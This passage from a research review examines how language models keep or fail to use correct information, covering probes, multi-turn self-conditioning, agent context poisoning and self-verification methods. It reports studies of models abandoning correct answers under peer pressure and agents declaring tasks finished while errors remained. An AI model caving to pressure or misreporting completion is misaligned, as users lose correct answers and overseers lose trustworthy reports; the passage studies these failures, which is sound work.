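A network can also contain the correct value while the model outputs a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a word such as "apple" to KEY1 and another, such as "banana", to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word 20 percent of the time. When it chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer identified the right one 74 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. In harder versions, the probe succeeded 12 to 39 percent of the time.

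Karim and colleagues express the difference using mutual information, I(V; X), which measures how much X reduces uncertainty about V. If V is the correct word, H the activations and Y the model's choice among the candidates, then

available information = I(V; H) and used information = I(V; Y).

Used information cannot exceed available information, because the model's choice is calculated from the activations. With M equally likely candidates and an error rate of ε, the used information is at least

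log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1),

where h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. Identifying one word among 50 takes 5.6 bits. The model's choice was right 25.5 percent of the time, which gives at least 0.6 bits. The probe's 74 percent would give more than 3 bits, although this is only a rough comparison because the probe's result covers errors alone.

Being able to decode the correct word doesn't show that the network registers its answer as wrong. The network may represent both "apple" and "banana" without comparing either with what it writes. The probe also learned from labelled answers, so it may pick out the right word using a rule that the network doesn't apply.

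Karim and colleagues also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones, a method called activation patching. Outputs from late attention layers tended to shift the answer towards the correct word, while those from late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, tended to shift it away. This is evidence about how the model comes to produce a wrong word instead of the right one, but it doesn't identify an error signal.

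Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 when each filler passage was 1,024 tokens long. The repetition makes the information easier to use, but it also gives the model the answer again.

### How much the output already reveals

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) present the main challenge to these claims of hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, and one change made each of the others invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on argument structures absent from its training data.

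Most of this information was already in the output. Before choosing a token, the model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and the margin is the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO". The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose the margin is 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions, and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. The margins rank the conclusions perfectly, but the model answers "YES" to all four because every margin is above zero. A threshold of 4.5 would make every answer correct.

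Choosing one threshold in this way raised the real model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on argument structures not used to choose it. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins towards zero. Reasoning before the answer raised accuracy to 90 percent, probably because it added computation. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

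The probe's advantage was even less clear when models wrote their own conclusions. For Qwen3-4B, ten features of the visible answer, including its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probes did (AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, versus 0.82 to 0.84), because many of the wrong answers were visibly incomplete.

Villuri and colleagues don't fully explain Yuan and colleagues' result, because the probe on Qwen2.5-3B also did much better than the model's own probability that an answer was true. But Yuan and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens, so a probe at the last token could recognise a solution that stopped before giving an answer. The paper doesn't report how many solutions did.

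In reasoning models, the advantage of hidden-state probes over visible text also appears small. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. Their probes predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for eleven features of the text.

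Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, meaning the first step after which almost none of the continuations they generated reached the right answer. No single probe located this step better than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. The labels are noisy because they came from at most 16 continuations per point, and the activations may contain information that these probes missed. So far, there is better evidence that activations can predict a wrong answer than that they mark the mistaken step.

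### Premises that remain after a model gives in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined whether a model that gives up a correct answer still represents the facts behind it. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain. After the model answered correctly, three simulated peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

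Ni and Zou used a Jacobian lens to estimate which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to write. The lens needs no examples labelled for this task, so it avoids the risk that a probe learns the task itself. They measured how often the original intermediate fact was among the lens's top 100 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated name.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Original fact readable, answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Original fact readable, answer hidden |
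|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The readings cover only replies in which the model gave in and stated the peers' answer. In three of the four models, the original fact often remained readable in these replies. It was readable in all four when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)", so the network could work the fact out again from the question.

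Hiding the earlier answer also made three models more likely to give in, most of all Qwen3.5-4B. Llama, the only model whose earlier answer was in an assistant turn, became less likely to give in. Its prompt format differed in other ways too, so the assistant label may not be the reason.

Ni and Zou then added the original fact's direction to the activations of models that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 percent when they added an unrelated fact's direction. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19 and 9 percent. Adding the original fact's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The Qwen models could still use the fact to reach the original answer, at least when it was strengthened. The test was exploratory, and Ni and Zou picked the best strength after seeing the results. They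 also stress that representing a fact isn't the same as believing it.

### Testing whether the network uses an error signal

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, points out that later layers may never use the information a probe reads. The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one that affects behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive a model's answers.

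To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and measure what the model does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier method by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions a probe had found and measured the change in performance. Armstrong ran this kind of test by removing the commitment direction, but none of the error-probe studies provides comparable evidence that a signal makes a model correct itself.

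Such a test would need errors that a model sometimes corrects. Suppose the model corrects 40 percent of them, but only 10 percent when researchers remove the error direction after the mistake. If removing a random direction leaves the rate near 40 percent, and the model's other abilities are unaffected, the model probably uses the signal to start corrections. Strengthening the direction should then produce more corrections of real errors, and perhaps some needless corrections of accurate statements. Repeating the test on models trained with corrections could show whether training strengthens the signal or its effect on the reply.

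The same test could help explain Tsui's blind spot if researchers placed identical errors in assistant turns and user messages. A weaker signal in the assistant turns would suggest that the network detects fewer errors there. If the signal were equally strong in both but led to fewer corrections in the assistant turns, the network would be using it differently there.

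## Earlier mistakes and failed plans in long-running agents

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a database, and reading the results. A task can take hundreds of steps, and each step adds the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result to the prompt. When the prompt gets too long, the software running the model often has the model summarize the steps so far, then deletes the original steps.

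Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes one such agent, Gemini Plays Pokémon, which played Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns a summary replaced its list of actions, and every 1,000 turns the agent compressed the summaries again. It also kept a list of goals and contingency plans. Every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticised the agent's play. Much of what the agent read was therefore text Gemini had written earlier.

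A mistake can persist in the transcript, or in a summary long after the original step is gone. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that early errors can spread through the environment as well as the context. If an agent saves a wrong number to a file, deleting that step from its history leaves the number in the file.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

The calculation for independent errors in a text also applies to an agent's steps. With accuracy p per step, the number of steps H that an agent completes without an error at a success rate s is

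H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps until half of runs contain an error | Steps until a fifth of runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues use this relation to argue that small gains on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, even though such gains look like slowing progress. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never repairs a mistake.

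### Running totals with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues' lookup-and-add task tests the first assumption. The models had to look up words' values, between −99 and 99, in a 100-word dictionary and reply with only the running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn would fail about that often.

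The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when doing only one of these tasks. They slowly lost accuracy when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and they did even worse when they also had to look the numbers up.

Self-conditioning can affect a run only once the history contains a mistake, so it can't explain how soon the first mistake comes. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1 percent per step with a clean history and 5 percent once the history contains an error. About half of its runs will have an error within the first 69 steps, the same as if the rate stayed at 1 percent, but over 1,000 steps it will make about 46 errors on average instead of 10.

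In the test with planted errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect. Accuracy fell in these models too as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, so scale largely solved the problem of length over 100 turns but not that of earlier errors.

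Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including patterns of wrong answers. This resembles the author inference Andreas describes.

Thinking mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even after a history of only wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result more than a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn is more independent. They also observed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. This observation is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of accuracy, because a total recomputed from all the words wouldn't count as a correct update of a wrong one.

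Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma 3. Testing this was difficult because when the researchers left earlier reasoning out of the history, the models stopped writing any, even though the prompt asked for it. The researchers therefore generated artificial reasoning for the earlier turns, and accuracy still fell as errors became more common.

Other evidence suggests that errors in the prompt remain a problem on harder tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts in the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10 to 20 percent, and the new solutions tended to contain errors with a similar structure. The effect remained even when a model had successfully verified its work or received outside feedback. Unlike a wrong total, a failed solution contains an approach that a model can reuse.

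### Verification prompts and a sliding window

Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies on the lookup-and-add task. First, they instructed the models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

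The second remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the prompt. Gemma 3 12B performed better the smaller the window was. A smaller window contains fewer mistakes, but it also makes the prompt shorter, and this test doesn't separate the two benefits.

The window suits this task because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word. But an agent that repairs software may need an instruction from the first message or the result of a test it ran 80 steps ago. The window can stop old mistakes from causing new ones, but it can't correct a wrong total, which stays in the window because the model needs the last total to continue.

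### Carrying a counter

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates these problems by scoring several parts of the same step. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each containing a code, two numbers and a random token. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, repeat the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

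In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers stayed rare, with no clear increase, but the model got worse at recognising duplicates. The chance of a first duplicate error at any step rose from 0.19 percent before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. The model reported 39 new codes as duplicates after step 200, compared with one before.

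Serval then repeated this analysis using only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run. Duplicate errors still became more common after step 200. Only five such errors occurred after that point on each of the two computers used, but they suggest that a decline late in a run needn't come from self-conditioning.

The counter stayed correct where Sinha's running total failed, probably because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and addition showed no clear change.

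About 100 steps into another test, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own replies. All 20 runs carried the wrong count forward. The later steps would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, because each one adds one to the previous value. The model was also following instructions, since the task requires the count to continue from the previous line.

A message with the correct count before each record corrected the counter in all 20 runs within two steps. In another 20 runs of 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the same reminder prevented every counter error, whereas errors occurred in 15 runs without it and in 19 runs with neutral text of the same length. When Serval gave the reminder only once, after the first error, the counter recovered and stayed correct in four of 15 runs, recovered for at least five steps and then failed in four, and never recovered in five.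 The experimenter supplied the correct count, which a deployed agent would have to get from a reliable outside source.

### Failing investments

A failed plan, unlike a wrong number, gives the agent a reason to keep acting. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more resources into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested for this in o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

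The first study follows a classic experiment with people. The model played a financial executive and gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then received five years of results for that division and split another $20 million between the two. In the comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows the average amount that went to the division funded first.

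| Who chose the division first | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in the original experiment invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave a failing division slightly less when the model itself had made the first choice. In a second study, the model advised an executive who wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly. It supported the plan in none of 500 runs.

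In the third study, two instances of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after a failed investment. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2 percent of runs when one instance had the final say, and in 99.2 percent when the two decided as equals. But the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the same two percentages as each group's average share of money for one division, which suggests a copying error. It also gives an overall average share of 48.7 percent, although two groups of almost equal size should average about 73. The study had no condition in which the investment had done well, so it can't show whether the models were responding to the failure or would have favoured one division anyway.

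In the fourth study, the model escalated strongly even though it had made no earlier decision. A system prompt described an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years, held stock options that depended on it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave this division 69 percent of a new 50 million dollar budget. It had written nothing about the division beforehand, so the result shows the influence of a role and its incentives, not of earlier assistant turns. Barkett and colleagues applied all these pressures at once and did not test a version without them.

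The first study is the most relevant to consistency pressure because the model itself made the first choice. The model also received clear figures on the division's performance and an explicit request to decide again, whereas an agent in the middle of a task often has neither.

### False beliefs in an agent's notes

Gemini Plays Pokémon spent many hours looking for tea, an item that doesn't exist in its version of the game. At one point a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to bring him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. The agent repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and tried to find it or give it to the guard.

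The false belief came from pretraining, so a fresh agent could have made the same mistake. *Gemini 2.5* attributes some of the agent's most stubborn errors to "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. These errors could take a very long time to undo, and they led the agent to pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. The second Gemini instance, whose job included pointing out hallucinations, also caused some of these fixations.

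For a second run, the developer told the agent to play like someone new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events and item locations. The agent then avoided several false beliefs of this kind, although the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. This is consistent with the beliefs coming from pretraining, but it doesn't show how much the notes prolonged them. Testing that would require erasing the false entries during a run and letting the agent continue.

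Notes can also cause harm by omitting information. Sinha and colleagues examined failed agent runs that another team had annotated. In one run of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent's memory left out which objects it had visited and what it had seen there, and its later notes omitted the same details. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld, 33 percent in WebShop, an online shopping test, and 20 percent in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These estimates are rough because the researchers searched the annotations for repeated mistakes and had no control runs.

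*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies agents that write general rules from their own experience, use them in new tasks, and then write more rules from the results. It reports associations between earlier and later rules. These are consistent with errors being copied, but they could also arise because the tasks were similar.

Software often returns an agent's notes to the model in a system message or a tool result, and in those cases the assistant label can't explain why the agent relies on them. In the role-swap test by Chen and colleagues, models were more likely to reject a false step when a copy of it appeared in a block labelled "memory". But they also had an explicit instruction to look for errors, whereas an agent normally reads its notes to act on them.

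### When the history and the environment disagree

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that correcting an earlier mistake in the history can make matters worse. This suggests that the model reading the mistake is not the only way it does harm. They used a test in which an agent fills the slots of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, changed the history but left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that held the correct value at the end.

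| Change to the history | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Neutral note added | 51% |
| Note added that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Earlier action rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but only the note identifies the grid as wrong. After the rewritten action, the agent has no reason to return to that slot. This can't be the full explanation, because most of the loss was on other slots.

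The note also came in a user message, while the rewritten value was in the agent's own action. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test a false note or a truthful change to the action, so the speaker's role may explain part of the difference. The runs came from other models, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't written the mistakes they inherited.

A second experiment changed only a tool's reply, which isn't part of an assistant turn. It used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and stopped the agent just after it changed a database. The reply reported either success or failure, and the researchers either kept or reversed the database change. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

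| State of the database | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points compared with a true report of failure. A false report of failure lowered it by 10 points compared with a true report of success, and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated a change unnecessarily. In six of eight models, the effect of a success report clearly depended on whether the change had actually been made. An agent can therefore continue on a false assumption even when its own messages contain no mistakes. Part of the effect may come from differences in wording between the two reports, since the failure report included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

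### Recovery in recent agents

Agents often correct themselves without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and checked whether the agent later resolved each one. Agents resolved 55 percent of errors on desktop computer tasks and 33 percent on web tasks. The typical recovery took two or three steps, but the longest took 78.

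Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from errors more often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64 percent of them, Kimi K2.5 53 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 44 percent. Language models made the first annotations, and three researchers checked them all.

Partial recovery helped little. Agents completed the task in 60 percent of runs when they resolved every error, 18 percent when they resolved only some, and 21 percent when they resolved none.

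After an agent had recovered from one error, it resolved 76 percent of later errors of the same type and 48 percent of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier recovery gave it a solution to reuse. If so, keeping a mistake in context together with its correction can help the agent. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has resolved one of the easier ones will probably resolve the next.

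Small models make more errors that they then have to recover from. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79 percent of its runs on one tool-use test and 96 percent on another, and it had limited ability to recover unaided.

These recovery rates don't show how much the history itself slowed the agents down. *Recovery-Bench* comes closer to measuring this, because it starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed runs. Agents performed markedly differently in recovery than with a fresh start, and GPT-5, which did relatively poorly with a fresh start, did much better in recovery. Letta, a company that develops memory systems for agents, reported that agents in this benchmark did worst when they received the full action history (Letta, 2025). The developers attribute the difficulty to both damage in the environment and errors in the context.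 Letta's result and those of Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that a short, accurate account of what went wrong may be more useful than the complete record.

### Other reasons to persist

An agent may continue with a failed plan even if its earlier text has no hold on it. Kadu and Krishnan, in *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, describe agents that commit early to a wrong approach, get uninformative feedback and try small variations until they run out of steps. With poor feedback, trying again can be reasonable. Suppose an approach has a 50 percent chance of being right, and a right approach works on only one attempt in five. After five failures, the probability that it is right is still

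(0.5 × 0.8⁵) / (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 0.25.

A single informative error message could have resolved the problem after the first attempt. Deleting the history would make things worse here, because the agent would forget it had already failed five times.

An agent's goal can have a similar effect. If its instructions require it to get past a guard and don't allow it to stop and report a problem, it has to keep trying. In Barkett's fourth study, the role included a financial motive to support the failing division.

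Training that rewards finished tasks could also teach an agent to declare success too early. In the original grid runs that Pakhomov and colleagues used, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid contained a wrong value. But the tool had confirmed that each wrong value was saved, so the agents may have lacked feedback rather than been too eager to finish. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing agents trained with different rewards.

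To test the other causes, researchers could stop an agent during a failing plan and restart it from the same state under different conditions. The first condition would replace the agent's plans and arguments with neutral text but keep the tool results and a plain list of failed attempts. If the agent then changed course more often than in unchanged reruns, its earlier text was part of the cause. The second would leave the agent's text unchanged and add an informative error message. The third would change only the goal, so that reporting failure counted as an acceptable result. Pakhomov and colleagues have shown that such restarts are practical, but they changed single actions and tool replies, not whole plans.

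## Checking answers and restarting in a fresh context

Developers can restart a model in a fresh context as a remedy as well as an experiment. If a mistake does harm because it is in the prompt, the model may do better when it checks its answer or continues the task without the mistake in its context. These remedies change the model's input but not its parameters.

### Chain-of-Verification

Zhang and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could reject most of its own false claims in a new session. A few months later, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure around the same ability:

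1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the draft's factual claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It reads the draft and the results of the checks, and writes a revised answer.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about where each of them was born and answers Chicago, Queens in New York City, and Boston. The revised list keeps Trump and drops the other two. The model could give all three birthplaces, but it had not used them when it wrote the first list.

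Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers them in a separate prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. In a further version, the model also explicitly compares each answer with the draft. The table shows the share of names or facts that Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, got right.

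| Version | Professions by city | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint (draft in view) | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored (draft hidden) | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in every test, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. In the biography test, checking with the draft in view added 5 percentage points, hiding the draft added 3 more, and the explicit comparison added another 8. The model without checks wrote only one answer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

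The revised answers were shorter. On the questions about professions, the two-step version reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were correct gives about 9.3 correct and 7.3 false facts before the checks, and 8.8 correct and 3.5 false after the version with the comparison.

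Only about 17 percent of the names in the model's first lists were right, but it answered about 70 percent of the individual check questions correctly. Its errors on the other 30 percent limit what the method can do. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data, the procedure may confirm a wrong answer.

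The wording of a check also affects the result. In the factored version, open questions gave 22 percent precision on Wikipedia categories and yes-or-no questions gave 19 percent. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. A question can also carry the mistake into the new prompt, even when the draft is hidden. For example, "Who attended the opening of the Suez Canal in 1859?" repeats the wrong year. Asking "When did the Suez Canal open?" avoids this.

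The final comparison can introduce new errors. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, a draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico. They say the answer, 1836, should reveal an inconsistency. But both dates are correct because they belong to different events, so a model that followed the example would remove a true statement.

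### Review in the same conversation

A simpler method is to ask the model to review its answer and try again, with everything earlier still in its context. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using school-level word problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The table shows accuracy before review and after two rounds of review.

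| Model | Word problems, first answer | Word problems, after reviews | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

The models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions in each set, so the smallest losses could be chance, but the larger ones are clear. Earlier studies had reported success because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which prevents a model from abandoning a right answer. When stopped this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on the common-sense questions.

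Sampling several fresh answers worked better. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, a majority vote over nine answers raised accuracy on the word problems from 76.7 to 88.2 percent. Accuracy was 83.0 percent when three instances of the model debated each problem instead, also producing nine responses.

Consistency pressure would make a model keep its answer, so it doesn't seem to explain these losses. On the word problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. A prompt to "report any serious problems you find" may act like pushback. Huang, Chen and colleagues did not run the same review in a fresh session, so their results can't show how much the conversation contributed.

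Results from newer models have weakened the 2023 conclusion. In Huang and Zhang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected wrong arithmetic answers and kept right ones when a user doubted them. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot.

### Fresh sessions and different reviewers

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed having a model review its finished work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. The paper tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and reported that the model found errors better in a new session than in the original one.

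The author's later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), removed most of that advantage. It excluded one of the same-session runs because 92 percent of the run's recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. The fresh session then scored 28.6 and the original session 27.1 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. The difference could easily be chance. The reviewer in the original session also saw the initial request, so the two sessions differed in more than their history.

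According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and did these reviews. But the errors were planted, so the original conversation probably contained no arguments for them. A fresh session might help more with mistakes that a model has argued for.

A fresh session can't remove an error that the model learned in training. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Ten are learned errors that the model repeats every time, and ten are slips that it avoids nine times out of ten when asked again. A fresh check would expose about nine of the 20 errors. More checks by the same model might expose the tenth slip, but none of the learned errors.

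A different model may catch more errors because it may have different beliefs. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by the same model and one by another model together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by the same model. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the model reviewing its own work.

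Models from different developers also share mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. It found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

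Before applying any check, a developer can ask whether the model needs its earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues took 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges each from two public chat collections. They had four models answer the user's later messages given different parts of the history, and GPT-5 compared each reply with one written from the full history.

| What the model saw besides the current message | Reply quality compared with full history |
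|---|---|
| User messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | Comparable for three of four models |
| Only the last exchange | Comparable for three of four models |
| User messages, with "[Response provided]" for each reply | Comparable for one of four models |
| Nothing | Worse for all four |

Quality therefore held up well with summaries or the last exchange, which used about an eighth of the context, and fell modestly with only the user's messages. Replies stayed on topic more reliably than they kept their quality. All four models stayed on topic about as well with summaries or the last exchange as with the full history, and two did so with only the user's messages.

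Results with overlapping confidence intervals were counted as comparable, but overlap doesn't prove equal quality. The judge also saw the full history in the main test and might have favoured replies that continued it. One of the researchers agreed with the judge's verdict on quality in 74 of 80 sampled comparisons.

The type of message explains much of the result. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of the later messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history, and including the assistant's earlier replies made little difference for these. The rest were follow-ups, such as a request to make an opening more inviting. Models did better on follow-ups with the full history, although responses written without the assistant's turns still won about 40 percent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30 percent for GPT-5.2.

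In the main test, the earlier replies came from the recorded chats, so the four models were mostly given text by other models. Huang, Choshen and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history. Two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then did better without those replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. A model's own text may mislead it more than another model's does, or the small models' replies may have contained more errors than the recorded ones, which came from frontier models of their time.

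The researchers also looked for "context pollution", in which an error or habit from an earlier reply carries over into a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3 percent), across 59 of 150 conversations. The most common form was keeping to an earlier approach despite a new instruction. In one conversation, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, asked for another method, t-SNE. With its earlier code in context, GPT-5.2 carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. Without that code, it wrote the new program correctly.

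The placeholder also partly restored accuracy on 103 of Laban and colleagues' divided word problems. In some of the problems it newly solved, the model had originally invented a detail early on and built on it, or had carried a faulty argument forward until it declared the problem impossible.

Short summaries may work well because they give the model less to copy. One user first asked for a function that splits text in a table, and later for a different function that splits Hebrew text. With the full history, the model largely reused the first program and never wrote the second function, but it did write it when given one-sentence summaries instead. Across the four models, summaries also made the median reply about 25 percent shorter.

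A developer could remove the assistant's earlier replies only when they are likely to be unhelpful, but this is hard to predict. Huang, Choshen and colleagues trained a classifier to choose between the full history and the user's messages alone. It preserved over 99 percent of the performance of always using the full history, but cut token use by only 13 percent.

### Resets that restate the user's requirements

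A context reset can also combine the user's scattered messages into one clear request. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, trigger such a reset when the model becomes more uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of each token's probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum covers every possible token v. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. The system averages H over the whole reply and compares the result with the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a fixed threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one request. A new instance answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

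The tests used Laban and colleagues' divided instructions. The table gives the scores on word problems.

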